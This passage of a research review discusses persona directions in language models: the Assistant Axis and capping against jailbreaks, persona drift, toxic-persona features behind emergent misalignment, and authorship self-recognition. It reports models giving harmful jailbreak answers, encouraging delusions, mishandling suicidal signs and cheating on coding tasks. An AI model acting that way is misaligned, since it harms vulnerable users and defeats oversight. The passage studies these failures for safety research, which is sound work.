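Here h is the residual stream, v is the axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h extends along it. If τ is 5, a state at 3 moves up to 5, while a state at 7 stays there. Capping eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

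### Drift during a conversation

Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from its default persona when nobody has asked it to play a role. Lu and colleagues had another language model act as the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical ones about AI and its possible self-awareness. In some longer case studies, drifting models encouraged a user's delusions or failed to respond properly to signs of suicidal thoughts. Capping made the replies safer when Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages.

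The selection model suggests that intimate or mystical conversations move the model away from the Assistant persona because they are evidence that the speaker isn't an ordinary assistant. If the position on the axis represents the log-odds of the Assistant, as in Bigelow and colleagues' derivation, each message should move the position by the amount of evidence it contains. Three equally informative messages might move it from 0 to −1, −2 and then −3. The content of a message should then predict the change in position better than it predicts the resulting position.

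Lu and colleagues found the reverse. They turned 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning, which explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. This looks more like a model that responds mostly to the latest message, with positions of −1, −1 and −1. The slow drift could then come from users' messages becoming more personal over time.

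The result doesn't rule out accumulation, because the latest message also reflects the conversation so far. If the position represents probability rather than log-odds, it could also stay still because the probability is already close to 0 or 1. A cleaner test would insert the same message after a long technical conversation and after a long emotional one. If the earlier conversation counts as evidence, the two replies should have different positions on the axis.

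The position is also harder to interpret because it is an average over the tokens of the reply. A reply about grief contains different words from one about software tests, even if the persona is the same. The axis could partly measure this difference in subject and tone, which would explain why the latest message predicts the position so well.

The axis also only partly predicts what a model will do next. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful question. In such tests, the model's position on the axis during the role-play correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation. Role-play answers near the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

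### Features that fine-tuning strengthens

Other directions represent particular traits. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which they derived from descriptions of traits such as sycophancy. According to Lu and colleagues, the vectors can steer a trait and detect how fine-tuning has changed it. Marks and colleagues emphasise that the same vectors respond to prompts and to training, and see this as support for treating training as evidence about the Assistant. This suggests that prompts and training act on the same internal quantity, but they could do so without combining as Bayes' rule requires.

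*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for features without specifying the traits in advance. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The search began by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning and selecting the features whose activity had changed most (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*). Steering then showed which of these features affected behaviour.

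The feature that most effectively made GPT-4o misaligned was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Among jailbreaks, it was most active on those that try to change the Assistant's character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* therefore calls it a "toxic persona" feature, which represents a simulated character rather than a single trait. The paper also found emergent misalignment in models without safety training, so it can't simply be the loss of that training's effects.

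Fine-tuning on bad behaviour also weakens features connected with the Assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identified the feature whose activity fell most in misaligned models. Steering with this feature brought the misalignment score below 1% in all of these models without making their answers incoherent. The web pages that most strongly activate this feature are instructional explanations. It may therefore represent an explanatory tone as much as a character, so calling it an "assistant persona" is an interpretation.

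In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and suppressed features related to the Assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents and linked the features to stories about villains and domination.

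These results fit the selection model's claim that fine-tuning reuses characters from pretraining. They are weaker evidence about where the features came from, because a document can activate a feature without having helped create it. Removing the villain stories from the pretraining data would test whether they helped create the features.

### Which persona wrote this text?

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) tested whether the Assistant is also a point of comparison for other personas. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The same model then read the summaries, either in one of those characters or as the Assistant, and answered whether it had written them. The results form a matrix with 23 readers and 22 writers.

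Characters recognised their own summaries best, claiming them with an average probability of 0.78. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. The probabilities were not symmetric, since the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

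To explain the Assistant's answers, G. compared two readings of each text using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are:

entropy gap = average entropy when the Assistant reads − average entropy when the writer reads.

Across the 22 characters in the Assistant's row of the matrix, the Assistant's claims fell as this gap grew (correlation −0.81) and as the distance between the character's activations and the Assistant's grew (−0.88). The gap and the distance had a correlation of 0.66.

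The obvious extension to other readers replaces the Assistant with the reader in question. It worked for the professor, the academic and the librarian, which are close to the Assistant, but failed for distinctive characters. For those, a different comparison predicted the claims best:

average entropy when the Assistant reads − average entropy when the character reads.

So a pirate's claims depended on how much less uncertain the pirate was about a text than the Assistant was, not on how the actual writer would have read it. G. then replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of 22 other references. The Assistant ranked among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive readers, but between 15th and 22nd for readers similar to it, perhaps because the difference in uncertainty is close to zero when a reader and the Assistant read texts almost identically.

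G. interprets the pattern as an implicit test of whether the current character or the Assistant wrote the text. This Bayesian reading is plausible but speculative, since the evidence is correlational and G. reports looking for the responsible circuit without success. A rule that chose between two entropy measures according to a reader's distance from the Assistant predicted held-out readers' claims with an average correlation of 0.47, which leaves much of the matrix unexplained.

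Entropy is also the wrong quantity for an exact Bayesian test, which needs the probability of the words that appear. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. The entropy is only 0.06 nats, but if the second word appears, the surprise is 4.6 nats. Entropy can therefore be low even on a text that the model would be unlikely to produce. G. also measured the probabilities of the texts and found that a character's advantage over the Assistant correlated at 0.73 with the distance between them, but the main predictors of the claims use entropy.

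The proposed reason for the Assistant's special role is also doubtful. G. suggests that the network can reach the Assistant from any character by subtracting that character's persona vector, which is defined as the character's difference from the Assistant. But researchers chose the Assistant as the reference point, and if they had chosen the pirate instead, the same subtraction would lead to the pirate.

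G.'s steering experiment shows that a direction related to entropy affects the answers, but not as expected from a likelihood test. Steering at every token moved the probability of claiming a text from about 0.05 to 0.99, whether the model or a human had written it, which resembles a change in the general tendency to claim authorship. Steering only the summary tokens, where the evidence is, made the model less likely to claim its own text, whether the steering was positive or negative.

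A smaller experiment gives the most direct sign of updating. G. had the model answer a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. He then measured the surprisal of each token in these answers under the original character prompt and under one that described a helpful assistant. Average surprisal was at first two to three times as high under the assistant prompt, but the difference shrank over the next several dozen tokens, as expected if the text gradually shifted probability from the Assistant to the character.

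The curves show a running average from the first token, so they keep falling even after the updating has stopped. If the assistant prompt added 2 nats per token for the first ten tokens and nothing afterwards, the average difference would still be 1 nat at token 20 and 0.25 at token 80. The total difference would be more informative, because Bayes' rule limits it, as it does the total loss on persona demonstrations. Heads that copy the character's vocabulary would also reduce the surprise, but that mechanism doesn't imply the same limit.

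### Control without inference

A direction that controls a persona is weak evidence of inference over personas. Steering sets an internal quantity and tests how later layers use it, while inference concerns how the text sets that quantity. Earlier work found a single direction that influences whether a model refuses a request, and explaining it doesn't require a posterior over kinds of refusal. The Assistant Axis represents a belief only if the model's position along it shifts with the evidence by roughly the right amount. Lu and colleagues' data on successive messages don't show this, and the experiment with the stars shows only that surprise moves in the right direction.

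The axis makes predictions that the selection model doesn't. Capping, which keeps the model's activation along the axis above a threshold, should restore the default whether a jailbreak or a long emotional conversation moved the model away from it, and it did so in the cases that Lu and colleagues tried. The selection model also doesn't imply that hundreds of characters differ mainly along one dimension, or that strong steering should produce mystical prose.

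The selection model predicts what kind of character replaces the Assistant. The axis places the angel and the demon at a similar distance, but a distribution over characters can distinguish them. It can also explain two results that the axis alone does not predict: a model that picks up old bird names also picks up other 19th-century habits, and the same cheating has different effects depending on whether the user asked for it.

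Researchers could use prompts, without changing the model's weights, to test whether it matters that the user asked for the bad behaviour. They would show a chat model ten exchanges in which the Assistant cheats on coding tasks, either at the user's request or without being asked, and then ask an unrelated question about ethics. Attention heads that copy demonstrated behaviour might produce more cheating on the next coding task in both cases, but wouldn't by themselves change the answer about ethics. If the model infers the Assistant's character, only the unrequested cheating should make that answer worse and the toxic persona feature more active.
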